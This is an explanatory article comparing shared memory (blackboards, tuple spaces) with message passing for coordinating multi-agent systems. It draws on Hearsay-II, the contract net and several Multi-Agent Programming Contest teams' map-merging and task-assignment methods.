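# Shared world models versus message-based coordination in decentralised multi-agent systems

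## What does it mean for agents to share a world model?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in the same environment: robots in one warehouse, say, or players on one side of a simulated battle. Each member is an agent, meaning that it perceives, decides and acts by its own control loop. A percept is one item of information that an agent receives from its environment. Out of its percepts, and out of what other agents report, an agent builds a world model, which is a stored picture of the state of the environment. (Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" for a neural network that learns to simulate an environment. That is a different thing.)

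Agents in different places perceive different things, so unless they share information, each forms a different picture of the world. Designers have two main ways to address this. They can give the agents a shared data structure that several agents read and write directly, or they can leave each agent with its own model and have the agents send messages. A message is information sent from one agent to one or more named agents, or to the subscribers of a topic.

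### Three agents on a map

Six roads join six numbered places into a ring, in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4 and back to 1. Three agents, A, B and C, start at places 1, 3 and 6. None has a map, and each can see only the roads that leave the place where it stands. A therefore sees roads 1–2 and 1–4, B sees 2–3 and 3–5, and C sees 4–6 and 5–6. A has to get to place 6, but it cannot work out a route from the two roads it sees.

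In the first version of the example, the agents share a map, which the program keeps in memory as a single list of roads. The list starts empty, and each agent writes its two roads into it. Once all three have written, A reads the list, finds 1–4 and 4–6, and sets off through place 4. A does not need to know who saw road 4–6, or even that C exists. Timing still matters a little, because if A reads before C has written, it finds four roads and no route. But B would find the same four roads if it read at that moment, since all the agents read the same list.

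With private maps, each agent keeps its own list, which at first holds only the two roads it can see. C sends A one message, "there is a road from 4 to 6", and A has its route. A's list now has three roads, while B's and C's still have two each. The agents needed only one message to complete the task, even though their three world models differ. But C had to know that A needed that particular road. Either C knew where A was going, or A had to ask, which takes another message.

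Suppose instead that every agent sends every percept to both of the others. Six percepts with two recipients each make twelve deliveries, and when the last one arrives, all three lists hold all six roads. The models are then identical, although no agent has accessed another's memory. This requires every message to arrive and all the agents to file reports by the same rule. The order of arrival doesn't matter as long as agents only add roads to a list, but it does when one report can replace another. If C reports road 4–6 open and A, having reached place 4, later reports it closed, B may receive the two reports in reverse order and keep the stale one, unless each report carries the time of the observation.

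### Medium, aim and decision

The example involves three separate choices that people often confuse. The first is the medium, which can be common memory or messages. The second is the aim, which may be identical models or partial ones that hold only the knowledge each agent needs. The third is who decides what each agent does. A chose its own route in both runs, but neither medium required this. A central planner could have read the common list, or received all six percepts by message, and then ordered A to place 4.

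A robot from the 1980s shows that medium and aim can vary separately. In 1986 Harmon, Aviles and Gage, of the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, described the Ground Surveillance Robot, an experimental vehicle whose sensor and control modules each kept a considerable part of the robot's world model in local memory. Every entry carried a value, an accuracy, a confidence and a timestamp. Each module broadcast its reports to every module on the network, and an interface at each module used this traffic to keep the copies consistent. A programmer working on one module saw something that looked like memory and could ignore where an entry had come from, even though the modules shared their data through messages. For teams of several robots, Harmon and colleagues proposed nearly the same machinery with a different aim. Each robot should model only what is relevant to its own functions, and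 two robots' models need to overlap only where one robot's function depends on the other's.

Who decides is just as independent a question. In 2001 Cavazza, Mead and colleagues, in *A Blackboard System for Interpreting Agent Messages*, described a prototype for Dropship, a Sony battlefield game with up to 400 units at once. Each unit sampled its surroundings and sent its percepts as messages to a central store. Rules applied to the store then inferred, for instance, that a unit with low health and an enemy in sight was under threat, and the system sent orders back to the units. Cavazza and colleagues call this "centralised decision-making for distributed agents". They had considered letting tactics emerge from messages among the units, but worried that the traffic would become intractable and that players would not understand the behaviour. The store held an interpretation of the whole battle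 while the units that supplied it still had only their local views, which makes it hard to equate a shared store with a shared world model.

In a decentralised system, each agent chooses its own actions, whether or not the data sit in one place. In a distributed system, the agents run on separate machines on a network. The three explorers with their common list are decentralised, but they are not distributed if they all run on one computer. Villadsen, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2012*, use "decentralised" in this sense for Python-DTU, a contest team whose agents share every new percept through common data structures on a single machine. Older papers sometimes use a stricter definition. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, counts a system as decentralised only if it has neither global control nor global data storage, which would rule out the explorers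 because of their common list.

Keeping these choices separate also matters when interpreting evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) distinguishes the information available to agents, the rules by which they communicate and decide, and the inner workings of each agent. It adopts an argument from Ao and colleagues that if one design gives its agents more information than another and also coordinates them differently, readers cannot tell which change caused a difference in results. A comparison of "shared memory" with "messages" has the same problem if the agents with memory see everything and the agents with messages see a tenth of it.

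### How a blackboard works

Artificial intelligence had a well-developed form of shared store by the mid-1970s. Carnegie-Mellon University developed Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, between 1971 and 1976. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) calls it the first blackboard system. The main account of the program, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980), reports that it interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener may be unsure whether a sound was "till" or "tell", and deciding can require knowledge of acoustics, vocabulary and grammar together. The designers put each kind of knowledge into an independent program, called a knowledge source, and had these programs work through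 a common store.

The store, or blackboard, had levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a time span and a credibility rating. Unlike the explorers' map, the blackboard could hold rival hypotheses, so "till" and "tell" could both be entries for the same stretch of sound until other evidence favoured one.

The contributors were programs called knowledge sources, each with a condition and an action. One of them, POM, read sound segments and wrote syllable hypotheses. A new syllable met the condition of another, MOW, which looked up words containing that syllable and wrote them on the board as candidates. A third rated every new or altered hypothesis, at any level. Most knowledge sources read only one or two levels, so hypotheses were partly directed at particular sources even though they were written to common memory.

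MOW typically proposed about 50 words for each syllable position, and every candidate could trigger further work, so the number of possible actions soon exceeded what the computer could carry out. A monitor therefore watched the board and queued any program that a change might concern. A scheduler calculated a priority for each item in the queue, ran the item with the highest priority, and started again.

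In Hearsay-II, what other programs had written on the blackboard made a knowledge source a candidate to run, but it ran only when the one scheduler they all shared picked it. Erman and colleagues stress that changes on the blackboard activate the knowledge sources without "some central sequencing mechanism", which is a fair description of activation but not of execution. Hearsay-II was therefore a good deal less decentralised than its picture of independent experts suggests. Its knowledge sources were not quite agents either, since none of them had its own control loop.

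Lecture notes from Cardiff University use a jigsaw to explain why a blackboard system might need a scheduler. A group of people can assemble a jigsaw on a common board in silence, because each of them can see when one of their own pieces fits. If the board is in a corridor so narrow that only one person can view it at a time, somebody has to decide who goes next. Hearsay-II had a similar constraint because it ran on a single time-shared computer. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* (1991) gives the scheduler a larger job: it should also keep the problem-solving on track and make sure that no crucial part of the problem goes unattended. Corkill considers this separate control component essential, and doesn't count programs that merely communicate through a global database as blackboard systems. Many people use "blackboard" more loosely, for any shared store through which agents cooperate by posting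 and reading partial results, and this looser sense is more useful for comparing media.

A blackboard in the looser sense does not need a central scheduler, and switching from messages to a blackboard made the Hubble Space Telescope's data processing less centralised. The older system, PODPS, ran on messages from a controller. According to the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI, 2012), the controller had to know where to send every message, and if a recipient died, control of the entire system became ambiguous. In the replacement, OPUS, the file system serves as the blackboard, and independent processes running concurrently act as the knowledge sources (STScI, 2012).

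### Tuple spaces, actors and contracts

A second kind of shared store came from research on programming languages. *Generative Communication in Linda* (Gelernter, 1985) introduced a language whose processes communicate through a "tuple space", a common pool of short records. The operation `out` adds a record, `in` withdraws one, and `read` copies one without removing it. A process requests a record by describing its contents. In the map example, C would add ("road", 4, 6), and A would request to read any record of the form ("road", 4, anything). If no such record exists yet, A waits until one appears. To mark the road closed, an agent withdraws the old record and adds a new one. Each withdrawal is indivisible, so two agents can never take the same record. C and A need no information about each other, and they don't have to run at the same time, since C may finish before A starts.

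Gelernter presents communication through tuples as a fourth model, beside shared variables, message passing and remote operations, and considers it closest to message passing. *Linda in Context* (Carriero and Gelernter, 1989) explains that a message ordinarily has a particular receiver, and only that receiver can read it, while a tuple persists and any number of processes can read it. The boundary between the two is less sharp than the terms suggest, but a workable test is whether the information stays somewhere that an agent arriving later can find it.

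The message-passing tradition starts from agents that have no common store. In the 1973 actor model of Hewitt and colleagues, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise it, each unit of computation is an opaque endpoint that can only react to messages. Smith's contract net of 1980 added a procedure for dividing up work. An agent with a task to assign acts as its manager and announces it, agents that could do the task send bids, and the manager awards the contract. In Smith's example, agent 25 needs sensor readings from a certain area, so it broadcasts an announcement that only agents with sensors there may answer. Agent 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award specifies two of them. The manager looks for a good spread of sensors and each bidder prefers a nearby manager, and they can agree on a contract without either holding a full map. The announcement goes to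 every agent to find the right one for the job, but it does not make their models more alike.

A contract net resembles a blackboard scheduler. In Corkill's account, a triggered knowledge source estimates the quality of its contribution and the resources it would require, and the control component uses these estimates to choose among knowledge sources, much as a manager chooses among bids. In a contract net, however, any agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another, and each agent decides for itself which announcements to answer.

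Researchers also began to study what the messages should look like. In 1994, *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, by Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, presented a message format and a protocol for handling messages, so that agents could share knowledge while running. The language draws on speech-act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking. According to the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, each message carries a label such as ask, tell, subscribe or advertise, and its content can be in another language. FIPA, a standards body, produced a similar language. Expressive formats take time to interpret, though. Cavazza and colleagues knew of both languages but chose a flat, fixed message format for Dropship, because the game had to read the messages at every time step.

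By then much of the field had moved from blackboards to messages. A blackboard with a single thread of control writing to it could delay the whole system. Researchers first linked several blackboard systems by messages, and later many dropped the blackboard. Both approaches have since returned in teams of language model agents.

### Eight combinations

Two media, two aims and two ways of deciding give eight designs.

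| Medium | Aim | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Identical | Each agent | Python-DTU, the contest team of Villadsen and colleagues |
| Memory | Identical | Central planner | Plausible: warehouse robots whose programs all read one floor map while a planner picks every route |
| Memory | Partial | Each agent | OPUS, the Hubble pipeline that STScI describes |
| Memory | Partial | Central scheduler | Hearsay-II, as Erman and colleagues describe it |
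| Messages | Identical | Each agent | The three explorers when they broadcast every percept |
| Messages | Identical | Central planner | Plausible: delivery vans that broadcast every road closure to one another while a dispatcher assigns every delivery |
| Messages | Partial | Each agent | The contract net of Smith |
| Messages | Partial | Central controller | PODPS, the older Hubble system that STScI describes |

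Some real systems fit the grid badly. The Ground Surveillance Robot comes close to the fifth row, but each of its modules held only part of the world model, and Harmon and colleagues allowed for filters on what a module reports. Dropship's units place it in the last row, but its central program works from a blackboard.

The examples in both rows that pair identical models with a central planner are invented. Such systems are possible, but the pairing is hard to justify. An agent that takes orders from a planner needs the orders and enough local knowledge to carry them out safely. A full copy of every agent's percepts is useful to it mainly as a backup, in case the planner fails and the agents have to carry on alone.

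## What did teams that had to choose do, and how did they fare?

Teams in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest have used several of these designs on the same task. Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has organised the contest since 2005, and *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues, 2020) describes its format. Each team writes a group of agents, runs them on its own computers and connects them over the internet to the organisers' server, which simulates a game in steps. At each step, the server sends every agent its current percepts and waits for one action in return. Agents have about four seconds to reply, including network delay, and an agent that misses the deadline does nothing in that step.

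The organisers mainly want to learn when agent programming languages have an advantage over ordinary ones. They can design tasks that favour decentralised teams, but they cannot control whether the agents within a team share memory or send messages. Each team therefore had to choose for itself, and many later wrote down what they chose and why.

### Agents on Mars

From 2011 to 2014 the contest's task was "Agents on Mars", in which two teams of vehicles compete for water wells. *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2013* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues) gives the rules. The map is a graph of several hundred vertices. Each vertex has a value from 1 to 10, and each edge takes a set amount of energy to cross. A vehicle perceives only the vertices, edges and other vehicles within its range of vision, and it doesn't know a vertex's value until an explorer, one of five types of vehicle, has probed it.

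Teams score by holding zones. A team takes a vertex by dominating it with its vehicles, and an empty vertex goes to the team that holds most of its neighbours. If a team's vertices close off an area with no rival inside, the team holds the whole area. A few well-placed vehicles can hold far more vertices than they stand on, but finding those places requires a map of a whole region, including values that only explorers can discover. Vehicles also need to find each other, because attacks can disable them and only a repairer can fix them.

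The task made sharing easy in one respect, because every vertex had a unique identifier that was the same for all agents. Two agents could therefore combine their maps by pooling their lists, as the three explorers did with their six roads.

### Python-DTU changes its medium

Python-DTU, from the Technical University of Denmark, switched from messages to shared memory while still developing its entry for the 2011 contest. Villadsen, Ettienne and Vester (2011), in *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2011*, describe the first version. It combined the organisers' Java library for communicating with the contest server, agents written in Python, and ActiveMQ, an off-the-shelf message server. Jython, a version of Python that can use Java code, connected these parts. Each agent subscribed to the topics it needed on the message server.

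This version had performance trouble when the agents exchanged percepts. Each component ran well in isolation, which suggested that the problem lay in how they interacted. The team dropped Jython and the Java library and wrote its own connection to the contest server in plain Python. Villadsen and colleagues report that this solved the interaction problems. They also planned to replace ActiveMQ with their own simple text protocol, which they expected to be faster still. The agents would have remained separate enough that one could be written in a different language.

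Villadsen and colleagues wanted their agents to exchange messages, mainly for modularity, but never built the protocol. In an appendix added after the contest, they describe their "pragmatic conclusion" to let the agents refer directly to a shared data structure. They write that this "freed us from all performance issues" and left more time for other work. They thought they could add a message system later if time allowed.

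The team replaced Jython, the library and the medium within a few months, so its improved performance doesn't show that shared memory works better than messages. It credited both the move to plain Python and the shared structure with curing the performance trouble. It had first suspected its route-finding algorithm, then traced the trouble to input and output. A message server adds input and output, so the shared structure may well have helped. To measure how much, the team would have had to run the same plain-Python agents once with the light protocol and once with the shared structure, but it built only one of these versions.

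In 2012 the team kept the shared data structure, so the agents still had identical world models, and the agents assigned goals by auction. Villadsen and colleagues give two reasons for running all the agents on one machine. The machine had enough computing power to meet the deadlines, and using several machines would have meant replacing the shared data structure with a message server and a simple protocol, which they had no time to do.

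Python-DTU came second in both years, narrowly in 2012. Köster, Schlesinger and Dix report in *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2012* that Python-DTU scored 48 points and the winner, SMADAS-UFSC from the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil, scored 51. Both teams won every simulation against the other five entrants, so the match between them decided the contest. SMADAS-UFSC won it by two simulations to one.

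How the agents shared information had little to do with the difference in that match. SMADAS-UFSC also used common memory, with its agents running on one machine and keeping the map on a blackboard. Updating the blackboard took so much computation that they could do it only every three steps, so the common map could lag behind what individual agents had just seen. Köster and colleagues attribute the result of the first simulation largely to how the teams bought upgrades. Teams earn achievement points, for instance for probing many vertices or for successful attacks, and can spend them on upgrades. Unspent points count towards the score again at every step. SMADAS-UFSC upgraded a single attacking vehicle early on, hoping to lure its opponents into upgrading many. Both teams earned 68 achievement points, but SMADAS-UFSC spent 16 of them and Python-DTU spent 48. By the end this gave SMADAS-UFSC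 32 extra points at every step, and it won by 127,546 to 121,312.

In 2013 the Danish group entered as GOAL-DTU, named after GOAL, the agent programming language it had switched to. Its agents no longer shared any data structures and relied on messages instead. The team came second again. This is about as close as the contest comes to a before-and-after comparison of shared data structures and messaging, but it wasn't a controlled test, because the language and some of the members were new and the number of vehicles had risen from 20 to 28.

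### Five teams in 2013

After the 2013 contest, the organisers put about fifty questions to each of the five teams. *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2013* (Ahlbrecht, Bender-Saebelkampf and colleagues), a companion to the tournament report of the same name, lists the answers side by side. Each team played twelve simulations and earned three points for each win.

| Team | In common memory | Sent as messages | Who decided | Points |
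|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMADAS-UFSC | The map and the positions of agents, on a blackboard | Calls for repair or attack, good zones, probed vertices, each agent's current action | Each agent, within assigned roles and a hierarchy of leaders | 36 |
| GOAL-DTU | Nothing | Map information, status of own and enemy agents | Each agent, though one explorer worked out positions for a zone | 27 |
| LTI-USP (University of São Paulo) | Only the description of the team's organisation | Every percept that changed the sender's world model, requests for repair | One agent picked the zones, and each agent chose its own place in them | 15 |
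| TUB (Technical University of Berlin) | Nothing | Every percept and every decision, to all agents | Each agent, though one extra agent assigned positions in zones | 6 |
| AiWXX (Sun Yat-Sen University) | One synchronised knowledge base | Nothing, since the agents communicated through memory | Each agent, by the team's account; one agent for all, by the organisers' | 6 |

The rankings show no pattern by medium. The teams that kept their map in common memory came first and last, and the teams that relied on messages took the three places in between. AiWXX tied with TUB on points and came last only because its score difference was worse.

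The two best teams were selective about what their agents shared. SMADAS-UFSC left each agent's health, energy and zones out of the common store, and GOAL-DTU tried to send as few messages as possible. The other three teams passed on nearly everything their agents perceived. LTI-USP filtered out percepts the sender already knew about, so its traffic was heavy at the start of a match and fell as the maps filled up, but it still sent every new item to every agent. This pattern does not establish that agents do better with only the knowledge they need, because Python-DTU had shared every new percept the year before, on much the same task, and had finished three points short of the title.

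The 2013 results do show that messages were fast enough. According to the tournament report by Ahlbrecht and colleagues, GOAL-DTU lost about 0.5 per cent of its actions to computational problems. TUB, whose agents sent every percept and every decision to all the others, never lost more than 1 per cent in a simulation. Both teams had 28 agents, whereas Python-DTU had 10 when it had trouble with percepts in 2011. That trouble therefore probably came from the particular software Python-DTU had combined rather than from a general weakness of messages at this scale.

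AiWXX took the idea of a shared world model furthest. Whenever one agent received a new percept, no other agent acted until the percept had entered the common knowledge base. This guaranteed that all the agents chose their actions from the same picture, but it also made every agent wait for the slowest update. AiWXX missed more deadlines than any other team, usually between 2 and 5 per cent of its actions. The waiting may not have been the cause. The team told Ahlbrecht and colleagues that, given a perfect network, the program needed only about 0.2 seconds to make all its decisions on a map of 500 vertices, and that its rented server had been down during the final contest. The organisers said that no team had network problems, but that some agents crashed or took too long to compute. Nobody has published measurements that would establish why AiWXX missed its deadlines.

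AiWXX also had weaknesses unrelated to memory. Its agents never used the action that parries an attack, and its two developers had not studied how other teams played. It held its zones only until an opponent attacked them.

### Who was centralised?

The organisers classify LTI-USP and AiWXX as centralised, TUB as a hybrid, and SMADAS-UFSC and GOAL-DTU as purely decentralised. Several of the teams' answers in the same paper contradict this classification.

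LTI-USP told Ahlbrecht and colleagues that its team was decentralised, since each agent had its own view of the world and decided for itself which vertex to occupy. The team said the hardest part of the work had been removing the previous year's central coordination. Yet in other answers it mentions a coordinator that determines the best zones, so the system was only partly decentralised. SMADAS-UFSC, supposedly fully decentralised, had a "coach" agent that set up and managed the team's organisation. GOAL-DTU described its system as generally decentralised, with some centralised features.

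The disagreement over AiWXX is sharper. Ahlbrecht and colleagues write in the tournament report that one agent received all the percepts and made the decisions for the whole team, but the team says that every agent chose its own action and that no agent could control another. The tournament report's description is almost identical to the one in the organisers' 2012 report, so the organisers may have reused it without checking whether the program had changed.

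Part of the trouble is that the organisers use "centralised" in two senses. Köster and colleagues called TUB's 2012 system a centralised approach "where agents share all their perceptions and intentions". That description covers where information goes but doesn't cover who makes the decisions. If AiWXX's own account is right, it was decentralised under the definitions used here, however closely its agents shared data.

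The organisers also doubted common memory itself. In both 2012 and 2013 they wrote that the large amount of data made it difficult to give each agent a central memory of the whole system. SMADAS-UFSC could refresh its blackboard only every third step in 2012, which supports their view. But the team won in both years, and in 2013 it won all twelve of its simulations.

### Why the ranking proves little

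No team in 2013 spread its agents over several machines, so none had to send messages between agents over a network or share memory across machines. SMADAS-UFSC and TUB saw no need to distribute their agents, LTI-USP had no time, and GOAL's support for it did not fully work yet. Only AiWXX gave a reason that concerned the choice between shared memory and messages. It considered sharing memory within one computer almost the most efficient way for agents to communicate. TUB said it could have distributed its agents without changing their design, which Python-DTU could not have done in 2012.

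Even for a single machine, five teams are very few, and they differed in nearly everything. They used four platforms or languages and invested between 150 and 840 hours, and the team with the most hours came fourth. SMADAS-UFSC and GOAL-DTU had seven members each while LTI-USP and AiWXX had two, so team size fits the ranking about as well as any column of the table.

The organisers also asked each team why it had performed as it did, and none mentioned how its agents shared information. SMADAS-UFSC said its opponents had tried to hold big zones, which are harder to protect than the many small ones it had chosen. GOAL-DTU credited its own strategies for controlling zones and thought the winner's were very strong. LTI-USP pointed out that the two teams ahead of it had far more people to test different strategies. TUB had built its team from scratch and ran short of time, and an avoidable bug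 made it lose a match it thought it should have won. AiWXX cited its server and a lack of time. Teams can misjudge their own results, but if the way agents shared information had made a large difference, at least one team would probably have noticed.

### Merging maps without common coordinates

In 2019 the organisers introduced "Agents Assemble", a task that removed the common identifiers. Agents on a grid fetch blocks, join them into prescribed shapes and deliver the shapes to goal zones. Each agent sees five cells in each direction and perceives everything relative to itself. At the start it doesn't know its own position on the grid or its teammates' positions. It can tell which team another agent in view belongs to, but not which member of the team it is. Obstacles also appear and vanish during the game.

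The organisers thought these rules might favour teams whose agents worked from their local views. But no team could entirely avoid working out which agent was which, because two agents can join their blocks only if each names the other. Ahlbrecht and colleagues report that, in the survey after the contest, teams listed merging local views among their most time-consuming tasks.

Two agents can merge their maps by calculating the shift between their coordinates. Each agent calls its starting cell (0, 0) and tracks its own moves. Suppose agent T1 is at (4, 2) on its own map and sees a teammate at an offset of (3, −1). The teammate is then at (7, 1) on T1's map. If the teammate is T2, and T2 is at (−2, 5) on its own map, T1 subtracts (−2, 5) from (7, 1) to get a shift of (9, −4). Adding this shift to any position on T2's map gives the same position on T1's map. For example, a block dispenser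 at (0, 6) on T2's map is at (9, 2) on T1's.

This depends on T1 knowing that the teammate is T2. If the teammate is really T3, T1 computes the wrong shift, and every position it later adopts from T2 will be wrong by the same amount.

The Requirement Gatherers (TRG), a team from Carleton University in Canada, identified teammates by matching mirrored sightings. If T1 sees a teammate at (3, −1), that teammate sees T1 at (−3, 1). *The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2020) explains that each agent reported such sightings to an "operator", an extra agent that took no part in the game. The operator looked for two reports that mirrored each other. If more than one pair of agents reported the same offset, it could not tell the pairs apart and waited for the next encounter. Once two agents had identified each other, they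 stored the shift between their coordinates and could synchronise their maps.

GOAL-DTU also began by matching relative positions, and occasionally matched the wrong agents. To prevent this, two agents that seemed to have met compared all the objects in the area that both could see, and accepted the encounter only if they agreed on everything (Jensen and Villadsen, *GOAL-DTU*, 2020). They then exchanged the positions of goal cells and other teammates, and from then on each agent announced its moves so that the others could keep track of it. The team didn't attempt a full map, because the terrain changed too much. Not having a map made the agents poor at finding their way, and in the match against TRG, about half of them were usually stuck by the middle of a simulation.

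LFC, from the University of Liverpool, won in 2019 with 22 points. TRG, which could merge whole maps, came last with 5, behind GOAL-DTU, which built no maps and came third with 10. TRG's maps were probably not the reason, since it had assigned half of its ten agents to obstructing opponents and the others had trouble coordinating well enough to assemble the shapes.

For the next edition, in 2020/21, GOAL-DTU considered putting all its agents on one coordinate system but decided against it. Jensen, Villadsen and colleagues (2021) explain in *The 15th Edition of the Multi-Agent Programming Contest* that agents would have had to settle on common coordinates whenever they met, and that keeping all connected agents in agreement would have taken extensive protocols. Instead, each agent kept its own coordinates and stored the offsets to those of its teammates. The agents exchanged only the positions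 of dispensers, goal cells and the boards where agents accept tasks, none of which ever move. For everything else, they relied mostly on what they could currently see.

Shifts can be added together, so not every pair of agents had to meet. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 already have each other's shifts, agents 4 and 5 have each other's, and agent 6 is alone. If 3 meets 6 while 2 meets 4, those two meetings connect all six. One agent in each group worked out the new shifts and passed them to the rest of its group.

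Identification took more care than in 2019. GOAL doesn't guarantee that a message arrives within the same step, so an agent with one matching report could not be sure that a second, identical one wasn't still on its way. The team therefore had every agent broadcast at each step, even if it had no teammate in view and its report was empty. An agent accepted a new connection only after it had heard from everyone. Even so, two agents looking at the same cells could disagree about what was there, because an agent standing on a dispenser perceived it but its teammates did not.

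Another complication of the 2020/21 map was that an agent that walked off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, with nothing in its percepts to indicate this. GOAL-DTU used this to measure the map. If two connected agents met again and the shift between them no longer fitted, one of them must have gone round the map, and the discrepancy gave the map's size. For example, if the shift was off by 40 cells from left to right, the map was 40 cells wide.

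But an agent that has lost track of its own position also produces a discrepancy. The team could then agree on a false map size, making all its stored coordinates unreliable. Jensen and colleagues found that false information had crippled their agents in five of their twelve simulations. They later traced some of the errors to a bug in the software that connected their agents to the contest server. The agents won whenever they scored. GOAL-DTU finished joint second with 22 points, according to the results published by the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, behind FIT BUT, a team from Brno University of Technology, which had 30.

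The most recent Multi-Agent Programming Contest took place in September 2022, and its organisers are still preparing the next one. The task was a third version of Agents Assemble. According to the contest, the winner was MMD, a two-person team from ELTE, a university in Hungary, that wrote its agents in Python. MMD won ten of its twelve simulations and finished with 30 points, eight more than the runner-up.

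MMD used a blackboard, to which the agents submitted all their percepts and which at first held a separate map for each agent. When two agents met, the program checked for mirrored sightings, compared what both could see, and accepted the match only if exactly one candidate remained. It then shifted one map onto the other, and every agent using either map switched to the merged one. Entries for things that can change, such as obstacles, carried timestamps. All the maps had usually merged into one by about the middle of a simulation.

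This is the single coordinate system that GOAL-DTU had rejected as too complicated. When agents coordinate by messages, each holds its own copy of the coordinates, and all of them have to switch together. MMD kept all its maps in one program, which could move a whole group of agents to new coordinates in one operation. Shared memory didn't help agents recognise teammates, and MMD had to solve that problem in much the same way as the teams that sent messages, but it made merging the maps afterwards simpler. The blackboard program also selected tasks and assigned agents to them, so MMD's victory can't be attributed to the merged map alone.

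## If every agent knows the same things, what is left to coordinate?

Once a team has merged its maps, every agent can look up where things are, but the team still has to decide which agent goes where. In principle, it can do this without further communication. If all the agents hold the same data and run the same deterministic procedure (one that always gives the same output for the same input), each will compute the same plan for the whole team and can carry out its own part.

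Robot football teams have relied on this idea. In *Sharing Belief in Teams of Heterogeneous Robots*, Utz, Stulp and Mühlenfeld (2005) reason that robots with the same beliefs and goals should come to similar conclusions. In their example, a goalkeeper deflects a shot and the ball ends up behind player 2, whose camera faces the other way. Two defenders can see it. One has a laser range finder, which locates the object precisely but gives little evidence of what it is. The other has a colour camera, which identifies the ball but locates it poorly. Both send their observations to player 2, who combines them. All the players then compute that player 2 is closest to the ball, and by a rule the team agreed on beforehand, player 2 turns and tries to score.

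Finding the closest player is easy. The calculation is harder when the best choice for one agent depends on what the others choose.

### Three agents and three goals

Three agents have to divide three goals among themselves. A goal might be a vertex to probe or a vehicle to repair, and a second agent at the same goal adds nothing. The benefit to the team of sending each agent to each goal is as follows.

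| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

If each agent chooses the goal with its own highest number, agents 1 and 2 both go to goal 1, agent 3 goes to goal 2, and no agent goes to goal 3. The team gets at most 12 + 9 = 21.

An agent that knows the whole table can do better by comparing all six ways of giving each agent a different goal.

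| Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Agent 3 takes | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 10 + 6 + 7 = 23 |
| Goal 1 | Goal 3 | Goal 2 | 10 + 4 + 9 = 23 |
| Goal 2 | Goal 1 | Goal 3 | 9 + 12 + 7 = 28 |
| Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 1 | 9 + 4 + 8 = 21 |
| Goal 3 | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | 3 + 12 + 9 = 24 |
| Goal 3 | Goal 2 | Goal 1 | 3 + 6 + 8 = 17 |

The third row is best. If all three agents make this comparison, agent 1 goes to goal 2, agent 2 to goal 1 and agent 3 to goal 3, without sending any messages about who goes where.

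Now suppose that agent 1 was beside goal 3 a moment ago, when its benefit there was 13, and has since moved away. Agents 1 and 2 have the new figure of 3, but agent 3 still has the old one. In agent 3's table, the fifth row adds up to 34, more than the third row, so agent 3 sets off for goal 2, where agent 1 is also heading. The team gets 21, no better than if nobody had planned.

If all three agents had kept the old figure, they would all have chosen the fifth row, and the team would have scored 24 with no collisions. The team therefore loses 7 points when one agent makes the mistake, but only 4 when all three make it. For this method, it can matter more that beliefs agree than that they are correct. Small disagreements may also do no harm. Agent 3 could have believed any figure below 7 and still have chosen the right row.

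### What has to be identical

The agents need the same data at the same moment, as agent 3's old figure shows. AiWXX ensured this by making its agents wait for every update. When the agents hold copies on different machines, keeping those copies synchronised is a separate problem.

The agents also need the same code, and enough time to run it, because each one does the whole team's calculation. Three agents can be assigned to three positions in six ways, but ten agents can be assigned to ten positions in more than 3.6 million. *Positioning to Win* (MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone, 2012) describes how UT Austin Villa, a team of simulated robots, handled this in the RoboCup football competition. Each player had to match up to eight players with eight positions on the field within a 20-millisecond decision cycle, but comparing all 40,320 mappings could take 50 milliseconds. The players therefore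 built the best mapping up from smaller groups, keeping only the best mapping for each group, since any part of a best mapping is itself the best for the players and positions in it. That left 1,024 mappings to evaluate, which took 3.3 milliseconds.

A team that recomputes its plan many times a second can also keep switching between plans. If the best mapping flips back and forth as the players move, they waste time turning round, even if they all turn round together. UT Austin Villa avoided this by choosing the mapping that minimised the longest distance any player had to cover, then the second longest, and so on. MacAlpine and colleagues show that if the players walk in straight lines at the same speed towards fixed positions, this criterion keeps giving the same mapping until they arrive.

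Agents need a fixed rule for choosing between equally good plans. If agent 1's benefit for goal 3 were 7, the third and fifth rows would both total 28. Agent 1 might then pick the third row and agent 3 the fifth, and they would collide at goal 2 even though their beliefs were identical and correct. This can happen if the program chooses at random between equal plans, or if two agents go through the list in different orders. A rule such as "among equal plans, take the one that gives agent 1 the lower-numbered goal, and if agent 1's goal is the same, compare agent 2's" prevents it, as long as every agent has a number that all the others know.

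Python-DTU's agents shared every percept, but the team still found an announcement useful for breaking a tie of this sort. When a repairer and a disabled vehicle move towards each other, both could take the last step and miss each other. Villadsen and colleagues had the repairer decide which of them should take that step, based on both vehicles' energy and paths, and announce the decision.

Finally, no agent can have private information that affects the plan. In 2013, SMADAS-UFSC kept each agent's health and energy out of its common store, so its agents could not have predicted one another's choices from the store alone when those choices depended on energy. An agent's earlier decisions can also be private, which is one reason to share intentions as well as percepts.

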